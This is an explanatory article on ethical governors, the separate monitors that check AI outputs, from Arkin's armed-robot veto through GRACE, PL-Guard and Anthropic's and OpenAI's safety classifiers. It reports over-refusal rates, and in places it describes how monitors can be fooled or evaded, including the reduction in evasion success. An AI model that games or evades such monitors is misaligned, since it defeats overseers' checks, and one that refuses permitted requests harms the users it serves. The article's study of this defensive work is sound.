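# Ethical governor modules: how separate monitors check AI outputs for integrity and drift, and how such monitors are validated

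## What an ethical governor is and what it checks

An ethical governor is a separate module that reviews what an AI system proposes to say or do and can pass, change, block or report it. The AI system under review, called the supervised system, might be a chatbot, a robot arm or a program that books travel. The governor compares each output with a standard that somebody has set. It does this after the supervised system produces the output and before the output takes effect, so filters that screen users' questions and audits of past logs are not ethical governors.

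Suppose a health service runs an assistant that sends 100,000 replies a day to the public's questions about symptoms and medicines. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old, and the assistant drafts a reply that gives a dose. The governor holds the draft, compares it with the service's rules and with the leaflet the assistant should rely on, and releases or stops it. A reply that violates the standard is a breach, whether or not the governor catches it.

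### The name, and the systems that do the job without it

The word "governor" comes from the steam engine. In 1788 James Watt fitted his engine with a pair of weighted balls that spun with it. As the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and a linkage closed the steam valve. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, defined a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its speed nearly constant when the driving power or the load changes. Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech borrowed the word in 2009 for a module that could veto a military robot's lethal actions. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that the field generally credits this module as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

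An ethical governor resembles Watt's governor in that both can be added to an existing machine. Watt's device did not depend on how the boiler worked, so an engineer could bolt it onto an engine already built. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, found a distinct piece of software or hardware that constrains an existing autonomous machine "very appealing" for the same reason. However, no instrument can measure the honesty of medical advice the way one can measure an engine's speed. Most ethical governors also check one output at a time and either allow or block it, whereas Watt's device adjusted the engine continuously.

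Since 2009, researchers have used the name for different kinds of systems. Dennis and Fisher describe a later governor, also from Arkin's group, that monitors conversations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers rather than an AI system. The disease limits patients' facial expressions, so caregivers misread them. When the governor detects cues such as raised voices, it intervenes with a remark or a gesture. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the name to a module for robot arms that combines a continuous risk estimate with a check against symbolic rules. In *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026), the "Governor" applies hand-written rules to a language-model agent's sequence of actions without interpreting what the actions mean. Sharma's *Gubernaut* (2026) presents a controller that tracks how hostile and repetitive incoming messages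 are, then instructs the model how calmly to answer. This controller is the closest of these to Watt's device, but it acts before the model replies, so it is not an ethical governor by the definition above.

Most systems that do the job of an ethical governor go by other names. Companies call them safety classifiers, guardrails or monitors. Researchers write about guard models, which developers train to classify inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed under a policy, and language-model judges, which are general models that receive a written standard in their prompt and rate an output against it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one such system, an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which evaluates the output of the company's image and video generators step by step and blocks unsafe material in real time. The difference in names matters because the classifiers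 and monitors have error rates measured on large sets of examples, while most self-described governors are designs with only a small demonstration.

A governor also differs from ethics built into the supervised system. Arkin's architecture included both. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) lists the governor alongside an "ethical behavioural control" that constrains the robot's plans as they form and an "ethical adaptor" that turns unethical actions into ethical ones. The nearest equivalent in a language model is safety training, which changes what the model tends to write.

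### What "integrity" can mean

Designers often say that a governor checks the integrity of outputs, and the word covers at least three different tests.

The usual check is whether the output follows the rules. For the medical assistant, the rules might forbid giving a dose for a child without asking the child's weight. Such rules can come from AI companies' published policies. In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2026) extracted 25 guidelines by hand from OpenAI's usage policies and the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, then cut them to 15 by removing those that were redundant, vague or irrelevant. One of the 15 forbids any output that classifies a person by sensitive attributes or personal traits.

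The governor also checks whether the output is consistent with its sources and with the record of what the system did. A reply that gives a dose of 15 ml when the leaflet gives 5 ml may be dangerous even if it breaks none of the listed rules. The same is true when an assistant tells a patient it has booked an appointment but the log contains no booking.

An ethical governor also checks authenticity, meaning that the output comes from the approved model in its approved configuration. Somebody may have swapped in a cheaper model or edited the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and the replies could still look excellent for weeks. Even a careful reading of the replies can't establish where they came from, so the governor has to check records or signatures outside the text.

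An integrity check tests one output on any of these counts, and passing on one is weak evidence of passing on the others. For example, the approved model can write a harmful reply, and an unauthorised server can send a reply that matches the leaflet word for word.

### What can drift

Drift is a change over time in how the supervised system behaves, measured against a reference period or a reference version. For example, suppose the medical assistant used to recommend seeing a doctor in three out of ten replies about chest pain, and six weeks after an update from the model's supplier it does so in two out of ten. A reviewer could find any one of the new replies defensible, because the change is visible only when the new replies as a group are compared with the earlier ones. Drift can also be an improvement, and a system that has been equally bad since its first day has not drifted.

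Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, use the word differently, for deviation from norms that builds up over a course of actions. Their complaint about existing governors is that these judge single actions or short plans, while many small and locally correct decisions can add up to an unacceptable result. The complaint seems right. Their remedy only partly meets it. They give each norm a satisfaction score $\phi_i$, negative when the action violates the norm, and a weight $\alpha_i$, and they define the deviation at each step as

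$$\Psi = \sum_i \alpha_i \max(0, -\phi_i)$$

This is zero whenever a step satisfies every norm. For a single system, in the basic form of the theory, a long run of individually acceptable steps therefore adds up to zero, and the total grows only when a step violates a norm in a way that an ordinary governor could have caught. For groups of systems, the theory adds terms for interactions, which could detect more. To catch the chest-pain case, someone has to write a norm about the whole run of replies.

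Two other changes are easy to mistake for drift in the system from the outside. The first is a change in users' requests. During a flu epidemic, the assistant gets far more questions about children with fevers, so its replies shift even though the model has not changed. The second is a change in the standard. When OpenAI puts a new model into production, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The number of breaches can fall sharply on the day of an adjustment even though the replies are the same. Like drift, both changes appear to the operator as a movement in the share of flagged replies. The operator might respond to a changed model by going back to the old version, but that would not undo a shift caused by an epidemic.

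### Why build a separate module

The oldest argument for a separate monitor is that a second opinion is better than none, and the model that wrote an output is badly placed to give one. Sharma argues that when the same network both writes and moderates, the two functions are "entangled", so any input that manipulates the writing can in principle manipulate the moderation. Sharma extends this argument to a second language model that guards the first, because it also reads the attacker's text, and proposes a controller that reads three numbers instead of text. This mostly shifts the problem, because a small language model produces two of those numbers from the user's message, and an attacker who fools that model feeds the controller false readings.

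Parziale and colleagues give a related reason for separation: earlier research suggests that language models rate their own output, and that of models from the same family, too favourably. In their design, one model writes a reply, another judges it, and a third repairs it until the judge accepts it. They ran 262 prompts through all eight ways of assigning two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to the three roles. The GPT judge found more violations than the Claude judge in all four pairings of writer and repairer, including the two in which GPT wrote the replies (621 against 398, and 613 against 368), so most of the difference may be that GPT is the stricter judge. The gap was wider when Claude wrote (1,763 against 445 with GPT repairing), which leaves room for some favouritism. The number of violations found therefore depended heavily on which model judged, but Parziale and colleagues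 report no human ratings, so it is unclear which judge was right.

A stronger argument, to my reading of the evidence at least as it stands in the literature, concerns revision.

A traditional safety classifier infers a policy's boundary from thousands of labeled examples, so developers must label new examples and retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the written policy as input each time they judge something. If the health service decides that its assistant may no longer discuss a recalled medicine, it can edit the policy the same day without changing the assistant. However, OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still judge content more accurately than a model that reasons from the policy.

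*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for separation, and proposes a governor built on explicit moral reasons. It argues that most AI systems combine the pursuit of a goal and the limits on that pursuit in one opaque decision procedure, so nobody can inspect the grounds of a decision. Limits that exist only implicitly in the network tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, people affected by a decision have no particular rule to challenge, and anyone who wants to verify the limits has to verify the entire system. An explicit module gives patients, regulators and testers specific rules to examine. Much of this argument, though, supports explicit rules rather than separation itself. A governor that is a large neural network can be just as opaque as the system it supervises, which leaves a patient who wants to contest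 its verdict not much better off.

### Why not to

A governor usually receives less information than the system it supervises. If the medical assistant replies, "Yes, you can take both together," a governor that reads only the reply cannot assess it, because whether the advice is good depends on which two medicines the user named. Parziale and colleagues deliberately withhold the user's prompt and the conversation from their judge so that this context does not influence the verdict. However, one of their guidelines requires the output to comply with instructions without violating ethical constraints, and the judge is not given the instructions. Giving the governor the whole conversation fixes this but exposes the governor to any manipulation the conversation contains.

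It also takes money and time. OpenAI has used as much as 16% of total compute on safety reasoning in some of its launches. To reduce this expense in areas such as biology and self-harm, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. In some circumstances it also runs Safety Reasoner in parallel, so that the user does not wait, and intervenes afterwards if there is a problem. That is sensible for a chat, but part of the output may take effect before the verdict arrives, which is serious if the output is a bank transfer. Repair can take more money and time than review. Parziale and colleagues let their loop run without a limit to see how long it would take, and in the worst configuration one reply needed 144 rounds. Every reply eventually passed, but this was nearly guaranteed because the loop stops only when the judge passes the reply. They recommend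 capping the number of rounds in real use.

Probably the most serious objection to governors, though the one that bothers engineers least, is that a team under pressure to release may rely on the governor instead of retraining the model. If the governor catches a fixed share of breaches, a supervised system that commits twice as many sends twice as many to the public, yet the governor's scores look as good as before. Sharma's tests of the Gubernaut controller offer a little evidence on how much training matters. Four leading models each wrote replies under provocation, and each judged the results. The controlled version came out calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of writer and judge, but the three pairings without a statistically clear advantage all involved the same writer, a model that was already calm. These results carry limited weight because the system's maker ran the tests, which measure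 composure and not harm. They are consistent with OpenAI's practice of training its models on its safety policies and then adding classifiers as a further layer.

### The vocabulary of errors

A governor can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of breaches it passes, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs it flags. Many papers report recall, the share of breaches caught, instead of the miss rate. OpenAI's small first-stage classifiers are "high-recall", meaning they let few breaches through.

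The base rate is the share of all outputs that are breaches. It depends on the supervised system and its users, so improving the governor does not change it. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are breaches. When precision is low, reviewers spend most of their time on outputs that had nothing wrong with them. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. A false positive rate of 1% means that the governor flags one in a hundred acceptable outputs, not that one in a hundred flags is mistaken. When breaches are rare, the share of flags that are mistaken can be much higher than 1%.

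Most governors produce a score and act when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more breaches but also flags more acceptable replies. A published miss rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

In this invented example, 1 in 1,000 of the medical assistant's replies is a breach. Its governor catches 95% of the breaches, a miss rate of 5%, and flags 1% of the acceptable replies. The staff of a real health service would see only how many replies the governor flagged and, after reading those, how many of the flags were right. To find any breaches it missed, they would have to read a sample of the tens of thousands of replies it passed.

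## Governors that apply explicit rules or predict consequences

Designers of the first ethical governors wrote each rule as a short logical formula that a person could read. A program tested whether a proposed action violated any of the rules, so anyone who disputed a verdict could find the formula behind it. A few years later, another group of roboticists built a governor that had almost no rules about actions and instead simulated each action's consequences. More recent designs try to bring explicit reasoning to language models, whose outputs are much harder to describe in a formula than the firing of a missile.

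### Arkin's governor for armed robots

Arkin's laboratory placed its governor between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain that if the controller proposes a lethal action that violates the rules, the governor replaces it with either no action or an acceptable alternative.

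The rules are prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set when a force may fire during a particular mission. Obligations to fire come only from the rules of engagement. The governor stores each rule as a record with its type, legal origin, a plain-English description, a switch that turns the rule on or off, and a logical formula. The rule against attacking cultural property has the formula "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", where "discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.

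The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. The governor first turns sensor readings, map data and mission orders into logical assertions, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It recomputes these assertions every time the controller proposes an action. If the target's identification is too uncertain, the robot is not allowed to fire, but it can move to get a better view.

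The governor then tests the prohibitions, and a single true one stops the action. Next it tests the obligations, at least one of which must be true, so a strike that breaks no law but that no order requires does not happen. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little collateral damage as possible. It also checks that the remaining damage is acceptable given the target's military importance, which a human assigns. With $D$ for an identified target, $F_i$ for the prohibitions, $O_j$ for the obligations and $R$ for the existence of an acceptable weapon and position, the whole test is

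$$\text{fire} \iff D \land \neg(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m) \land (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n) \land R$$

If any part fails, the robot does not fire. When a prohibition blocks the action, the governor also reports which one to the planning software, so that the robot can replan and the human commander knows why.

The laboratory demonstrated this in a simulated scenario loosely based on a real event. An unmanned aircraft patrols a route with orders to attack enemy soldiers, convoys and tanks inside marked kill zones. It finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller in this demonstration proposes to attack every enemy target it identifies, including this group. The governor generates assertions that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, is within the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. These assertions make the formula for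 cultural property true, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports the rule.

The logic here is trivial. The important decision was the earlier one to count the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The written rule protects cultural property, "including buildings dedicated to religion, art, science", and a cemetery is not obviously a building, so somebody had to make that decision before the formula could apply.

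Another scenario shows the proportionality step. The aircraft finds a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to attacking the convoy itself, and a standing order requires the aircraft to engage convoys. The governor searches for a place to release a 500-pound bomb and rejects positions where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It selects one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi, because the importance assigned to the convoy allows limited collateral damage. The weapon data and the table of acceptable damage were hypothetical.

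These scenarios show that the program can follow its procedure. They do not provide error rates, and any such rates would not have been meaningful, because the simulator supplied the facts that a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. Arkin said in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), that the prototype was meant to prove the concept and "was not intended to be fielded".

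The design assumes that a robot can accurately recognise targets and gauge its own uncertainty. Arkin and colleagues conceded that robots couldn't yet do this in most situations, but expected them to outdo humans eventually because they would have faster processors, more kinds of sensors and data from many vantage points. The assumption matters because the formula treats missing facts as false. If the robot can't confirm that the target is an enemy, $D$ is false and the robot can't fire. But if it fails to detect the cemetery, the prohibition is false too, and the governor finds no violation.

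The architecture does have a way of reacting to a bad estimate, though only after the weapon has landed. A companion module, the ethical adaptor, compares the damage the governor predicted with the damage that sensors or troops on the ground report, and adds to a running score that Arkin calls guilt. As the score passes successive thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, the most destructive first. In one simulated mission the governor predicted no civilian harm from a bomb, and ground forces then found two dead civilians and a badly damaged building. The adaptor computed

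$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75$$

against a maximum of 100. The two deaths themselves contributed only 2 of the 77 points inside the bracket. The remaining 75 came from civilian casualties and building damage exceeding what the target's importance allowed. The designers chose these weights arbitrarily, as they say, but the example makes plain how much moral judgement can sit in a few constants.

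### The health-care version

Arkin's group later built a governor that watches over Parkinson's patients and their caregivers. They replaced the laws of war with guides for occupational therapists, and the logical constraints with rules about when and how a robot should step in, for instance when one person starts to leave the room. The robot also models both people's emotions and tries to keep the caregiver's empathy from falling too low and the patient's shame and embarrassment from rising too high.

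Arkin told Weng that "the hard part is recognizing when dignity is being abridged". A microphone can detect a raised voice, but a long-married couple may shout across a kitchen without any loss of dignity, and a quiet remark can be humiliating. At the time of the 2017 interview, the group was testing the rules and interventions with people aged 50 or older, but not yet with patients.

### Winfield's consequence engine

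The governor that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield examined in 2015 relies mainly on predicting consequences rather than on a long list of rules. It uses a consequence engine, developed in Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The engine is a simulator that runs inside the robot and models the robot itself, nearby people and hazards. For each possible next action, it simulates the seconds that follow and scores how badly the robot and each person would fare. A short rule then filters the actions. If the people are equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule keeps every action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, it keeps only the actions that lead to the least harm for a person. The robot's ordinary controller chooses among the remaining actions.

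In 2014 the group tested this on small wheeled robots, one of which carried the engine while others stood in for humans. When a stand-in headed for a hole in the arena floor, the governed robot had to leave its own route to block the stand-in. This worked with one stand-in. When the group sent two towards the hole at the same time, the governed robot saved neither in 14 of 33 trials, one in most of the others, and both in a few.

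The robot failed because it kept switching between the two stand-ins until it was too late to save either. The engine recalculated the best action about twice a second and did not store its previous choice, so a small movement by either stand-in could reverse the decision. Each decision followed the rule correctly given the simulation at that moment, but the sequence of decisions failed. Batzorig and colleagues criticize existing governors for overlooking this kind of failure. A rule that kept the robot to its first choice unless the other became much better might have saved one person more often.

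Unlike Arkin's formulas, a consequence engine doesn't need anyone to foresee each dangerous action. It uses the same test to reject driving into the hole, pushing someone into it or failing to block someone's path. But the simulator has to include the hole and predict roughly how people will move. Two wheeled robots on a flat floor are easy to simulate. Applying the same method to the medical assistant would require simulating what a worried parent does after reading a particular sentence about paracetamol, and no simulator can do that with anything like the reliability of a physics model.

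The filter also has to serve the right purpose. Model checking, an automated search through all the states a program can reach, can show that the robot follows its filter, but a small change to the filter can make the same robot aggressive.

### GRACE: reasons with priorities

GRACE, which Jahn and colleagues published in January 2026, returns to explicit rules but allows one rule to override another. It can contain a robot or a language model, and has three modules. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible in the situation, such as "protect the patient's location" or "report a risk of harm". A decision module, which contains the original AI system, proposes a concrete action within those limits. A guard then checks whether the proposed action belongs to a permitted type, and blocks it if not.

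The moral module uses a "reason theory", written $\langle \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{D}, < \rangle$. $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of facts that can count as reasons. $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of default rules, which connect those facts to types of action and hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. The relation $<$ ranks the rules where somebody has decided which takes priority. It may leave some rules unranked against each other, and the paper's main example depends on such a gap.

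The example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules:

- $\delta_1$: if information is private, protect it.
- $\delta_2$: if the patient expresses an explicit wish, follow it.

The second outranks the first, so a patient who asks the assistant to share private information can have it shared.

A depressed patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals the patient's location, which is private, so $\delta_1$ applies, but $\delta_2$ does not because the patient has expressed no wish. The only permitted type of action is to protect the location. This rules out an effective call to the emergency services, so the assistant does nothing. The guard confirms that doing nothing discloses nothing and allows it, so every module has worked as specified.

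A human overseer or committee, called the moral advisor, then objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because it was foreseeable. The moral module adds a rule:

- $\delta_3$: if harm is foreseeable, report it.

The module ranks the new rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case. Only $\delta_1$, the privacy rule, had applied, so the module learns that reporting harm outranks privacy, but not how reporting harm compares with the patient's wishes.

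Later the patient writes the same message but adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. $\delta_3$ defeats $\delta_1$, so privacy no longer prevents intervention, but $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ conflict and neither outranks the other. The moral module therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to respect the patient's request. The decision module chooses between these options, and might consider how likely the patient is to carry out the plan or whether an intervention would succeed. In the example it decides to call for help. The guard then checks the call and can reject it if the number is not an emergency number.

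Jahn and colleagues present this freedom as a strength, since a neural network can take account of details that the rules leave out. I consider it a gap in the containment. GRACE is meant to remove moral decisions from an opaque system, but in this example that system makes the hardest one because nobody has yet ranked two of the rules. The record does at least show that the conflict was unresolved, so an advisor who disagrees with the outcome can rank $\delta_3$ above $\delta_2$ for the next patient.

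### What the GRACE prototypes have shown

Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and one for language models, but report no results for either. They leave it to later work to determine how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably the system keeps to its norms and whether it can learn from real human overseers.

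The reinforcement-learning version appears to continue a prototype that Dargasz (2025) did measure, in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A simulated robot delivers packages across a bridge on a small grid, where people wander about and may fall into the water or block its way on the bridge. The robot has duties to rescue anyone in the water and not to push anyone off the bridge. A scripted judge acts as the moral advisor and teaches the robot that rescue comes first.

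Over 1,000 test episodes, the robot delivered every package. Somebody fell into the water in 631 episodes, and the robot carried out a rescue in each. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, the same number of times it detected a conflict between its duties. Dargasz interprets this as the robot applying the ranking it had learned, and the matching counts support that interpretation. But the result only measures how well the robot obeyed the judge. Many people would say that a robot must not knock a bystander into dangerous water to reach someone else faster, and a judge who agreed would count the same 44 pushes as violations.

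In another experiment, a governor added after training prevented harm but left a delivery robot unable to do its job until it was retrained. Dargasz used a map with two bridges, one of them permanently blocked by a person, and first trained the robot without its filter against pushing. The robot learned to take the shortest route, which meant pushing the person. With the filter switched on, it pushed nobody, but it kept trying the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. After retraining with the filter active, it took the other bridge and delivered all 1,000 packages without pushing anyone.

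Dargasz also found that the judge and the robot could agree on a duty but disagree about what fulfilled it. The judge counted any step onto an occupied bridge as a violation, whereas the robot's network had learned only to avoid actual pushes. The judge required the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the robot went to whoever was nearest. The rewards used in training had led the robot to interpret the same duties differently, even though its reasoning matched the judge's.

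### Matching an output to a rule

All of these designs need a component that decides whether the facts a rule depends on are present. Arkin's governor must recognise a cultural landmark, and GRACE must recognise foreseeable harm. The medical assistant must not give a dose for a child without asking the child's weight. If it writes, "One small spoonful should be fine for her," the governor must work out that a spoonful is a dose and that "her" refers to a four-year-old. Something other than logic must extract those facts from the sentence before logic can combine them.

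Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, measured a governor that makes this division explicit. A language model reads the user's request and the draft reply, and answers a list of true-or-false questions, such as whether the request concerns weapons and whether the reply gives steps. The system takes the probabilities $q^T$ and $q^F$ that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False", and converts them into a probability for each fact:

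$$\hat{p} = \frac{q^T}{q^T + q^F}$$

ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts, then applies the rules. Under one rule, a reply is unsafe if the request concerns weapons and the reply gives steps. If any rule for unsafe replies scores above 0.5, the system recommends a refusal or a rewrite. Otherwise, if a rule for needless refusals scores above 0.5, it recommends a helpful answer. The original model then writes the final reply with these results in its prompt.

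Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. They compared it with the same model unguarded, with the policy in the model's prompt, and with a language-model judge whose verdict guided a rewrite. The counts below were calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Harmful answers to 200 unsafe prompts | Needless refusals of 250 safe prompts |
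|---|---|---|
| No governor | 44 (22.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Policy in the prompt | 0 (0.0%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Language-model judge | 12 (6.0%) | 13 (5.2%) |
| PL-Guard | 1 (0.5%) | 36 (14.4%) |

PL-Guard let through far fewer harmful answers than the judge but refused nearly three times as many safe requests. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of error is, and PL-Guard was tested at only one threshold, so a different setting might have narrowed the gap. The figures describe the final replies after rewriting, so they do not measure the governor's own miss rate and false positive rate. They also depend heavily on the scoring method. Another language model, Qwen, scored the replies with no human check and put the judge's harmful answers at 6.0%, while a cruder scorer that looked for phrases such as "I cannot" put them at 38.5%.

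More detailed rules helped up to a point. PL-Guard gave harmful answers to 2.0% of unsafe prompts with 4 true-or-false questions and to 0.5% with 16, a difference of three answers on 200 prompts. Going to 24 questions brought no further improvement.

The benefit of the design is clearest when the system makes a mistake, because its developers can trace the cause. One unsafe prompt asked how to obtain another person's official record. The language model gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the draft reply contained harmful instructions. ProbLog multiplied these to get 0.006, far below the threshold, so the system kept the advice. Chatterji and colleagues could see that the rules had worked correctly but the model had judged the facts badly. A judge that returned only "safe" would have given them less information about the error. They proposed adding questions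 about other people's records and the user's authorisation. They also admit that the test's label is debatable, since the reply directed the user to the proper government office.

Multiplying the probabilities also causes problems. Suppose the model is 70% sure that a request is harmful and 70% sure that the reply gives instructions. The combined score is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, and the reply passes, although a human reviewer with the same doubts would probably want a closer look. Multiplying also treats the two judgements as independent, although one misreading of the conversation could easily distort both. Chatterji and colleagues note that the probabilities are uncalibrated, meaning that facts scored at 70% need not be true 70% of the time, so the precise arithmetic can make a verdict look better founded than it is.

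### Objections to the idea itself

Some philosophical objections would remain even if governors recognized facts better. One is that a governor obeys rules and has no ethics of its own. The rules in Arkin's governor come from treaties and from the military that deploys the robot. A human soldier may decline a lawful shot out of pity, but the governor has no equivalent of pity. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that some people will see this lack of compassion as a serious deficit, but reply that the laws of war already contain much of the compassion needed, so a robot that follows them acts compassionately towards civilians and the wounded.

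That answer covers the people the law protects, but not the soldiers at the funeral, whom the governor spared because of where they stood. If they had buried their comrade in an open field inside the kill zone, none of the prohibitions listed for the demonstration would have protected them. Arkin argues more broadly that it is fair to compare robots with human soldiers, who commit abuses, and that robots might eventually behave more humanely. This is a reasonable standard, but simulations without error rates can't show that a robot meets it.

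Another objection concerns whose ethics the rules should express. Dargasz points out that no ethical theory is widely accepted, and that technical designs tend to assume one implicitly. For example, training a robot by rewarding good outcomes fits naturally with consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. Winfield's engine, which ranks actions by predicted harm, also leans toward consequentialism. Dargasz, like Jahn and colleagues, replies that people can often agree on particular reasons, such as that someone is drowning, without agreeing on a theory. This makes it easier to start writing rules, but it helps less with ranking the reasons, where differences between theories matter again. In GRACE, the moral advisor makes the final decision on ranking. Jahn and colleagues suggest that the advisor could be a user, an expert committee or a set of principles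 drawn up through public debate, and these might well rank a patient's wishes and safety differently.

Another worry is that no list of rules can be complete. Arkin told Weng that it is impossible at present to capture all of human morality, or even all the laws of war. He would therefore use the governor only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building, where a few rules cover most of what can happen. An assistant that answers any question from the public is not limited to such situations. GRACE adds rules as cases arise, which suits an open-ended system better, but a missing rule may be discovered only through a failure, as the duty to report danger was in the therapy example.

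## Checking each output with a learned model

The component that turns a sentence into facts for a rule is usually a learned model. Many governors go further and let the learned model make the whole decision. It receives the draft reply and returns a score or verdict, with no formula in between. Such a model can recognise "one small spoonful" as a dose without a written rule about spoons. The drawback is that the standard is harder to find, because it may exist only as a pattern in millions of numbers, whereas anyone could read the rule about cultural property in Arkin's governor. How an operator changes a learned standard depends heavily on the design.

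### One reply, step by step

Suppose a mother tells the medical assistant that her four-year-old daughter weighs 16 kg and has a fever. Three messages later she asks how much paracetamol to give, and the assistant drafts, "Give her 5 ml now and wait at least four hours before the next dose." The governor then has to check this draft against the service's rule about asking a child's weight.

The operator must choose how much of the conversation to send to the governor. The draft alone looks like a breach because it mentions no weight, and adding the mother's last question does not help. Only the whole conversation shows that the assistant kept the rule, and processing it takes more compute than processing one sentence.

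A language-model judge receives the text of the rule along with the material to be judged. A guard model works without that text because it learned from examples that people had labelled months earlier by applying the rule.

What comes out differs too. A classifier produces a single number $z$, called a logit, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

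A logit of −3 gives a score of about 0.05, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95. The governor releases the reply if the score is below the threshold. A judge model instead outputs a verdict in words, often with the rule it applied and a reason. A reason is more useful than "0.95" to a nurse who reviews blocked replies, but it is also generated text and can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

### Guard models trained on examples

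OpenAI, which offers guard models to other developers, points out that a guard model trained on labelled examples is fast and cheap to run. But its quality depends on those examples, and a health service that has seen a dozen dangerous dosing errors does not have the thousands needed to train one.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic got round this shortage by having language models write the examples (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Their classifiers stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic also publishes a separate, broader document about Claude's behaviour under the same name. The list for chemical weapons permits naming common medications and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

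A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless replies to each. The team translates and paraphrases these texts to add variety, mixes in harmless conversations collected from contractors, and trains a Claude model on the result. To change the standard, the team edits the list, generates new data and retrains. That takes longer than editing a prompt, but nobody has to label thousands of texts by hand. The permitted half of the list was essential for limiting wrongful refusals, presumably because a classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry learns to flag any mention of chemistry.

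Chat assistants display a reply as they write it, so a check that waited for the last word would delay everything. The output classifier therefore produces a score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. The score at token $t$ estimates whether the finished reply will be harmful, given only the text so far. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the reply. Since nobody can reverse a stop, what counts at any point is the highest score reached so far:

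$$P_t = \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

Training on this maximum alone can be unstable because the model learns only from the highest-scoring token. The team began by training on every token's score and gradually moved to the maximum.

Stopping a reply depends on the classifier's accuracy and on the software that acts on its flags. In one test, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

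The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. The team then lengthened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. The improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Part of the drop in refusals came from covering only chemical weapons. With the prototype's original list, the new method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38 figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. An assistant used mainly to discuss medicines would get many more of those questions than Claude.ai does.

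Sharma and colleagues also compared their classifiers with three judges made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the one behind the classifiers. One judge had only instructions, one reasoned before answering and one had 32 examples in its prompt. The trained classifiers blocked more harmful attempts than any of the judges, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less. Sharma and colleagues were testing their own classifiers and could generate as much training data as they wanted, but the result fits OpenAI's experience that training on many good labels can beat reasoning from a policy. No learned check stops everyone who tries to evade it, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this first version cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

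### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the written policy each time it makes a judgement, and returns its reasoning along with its conclusion. The health service could give the model its rule about children's weight, followed by the mother's whole conversation. A video-game forum could use the same model, without retraining, to find posts about cheating.

This design still relies on labelled examples, but uses them to teach the model how to get from a policy to a judgement, so that it can apply a policy it has not seen before. OpenAI trained the internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts.

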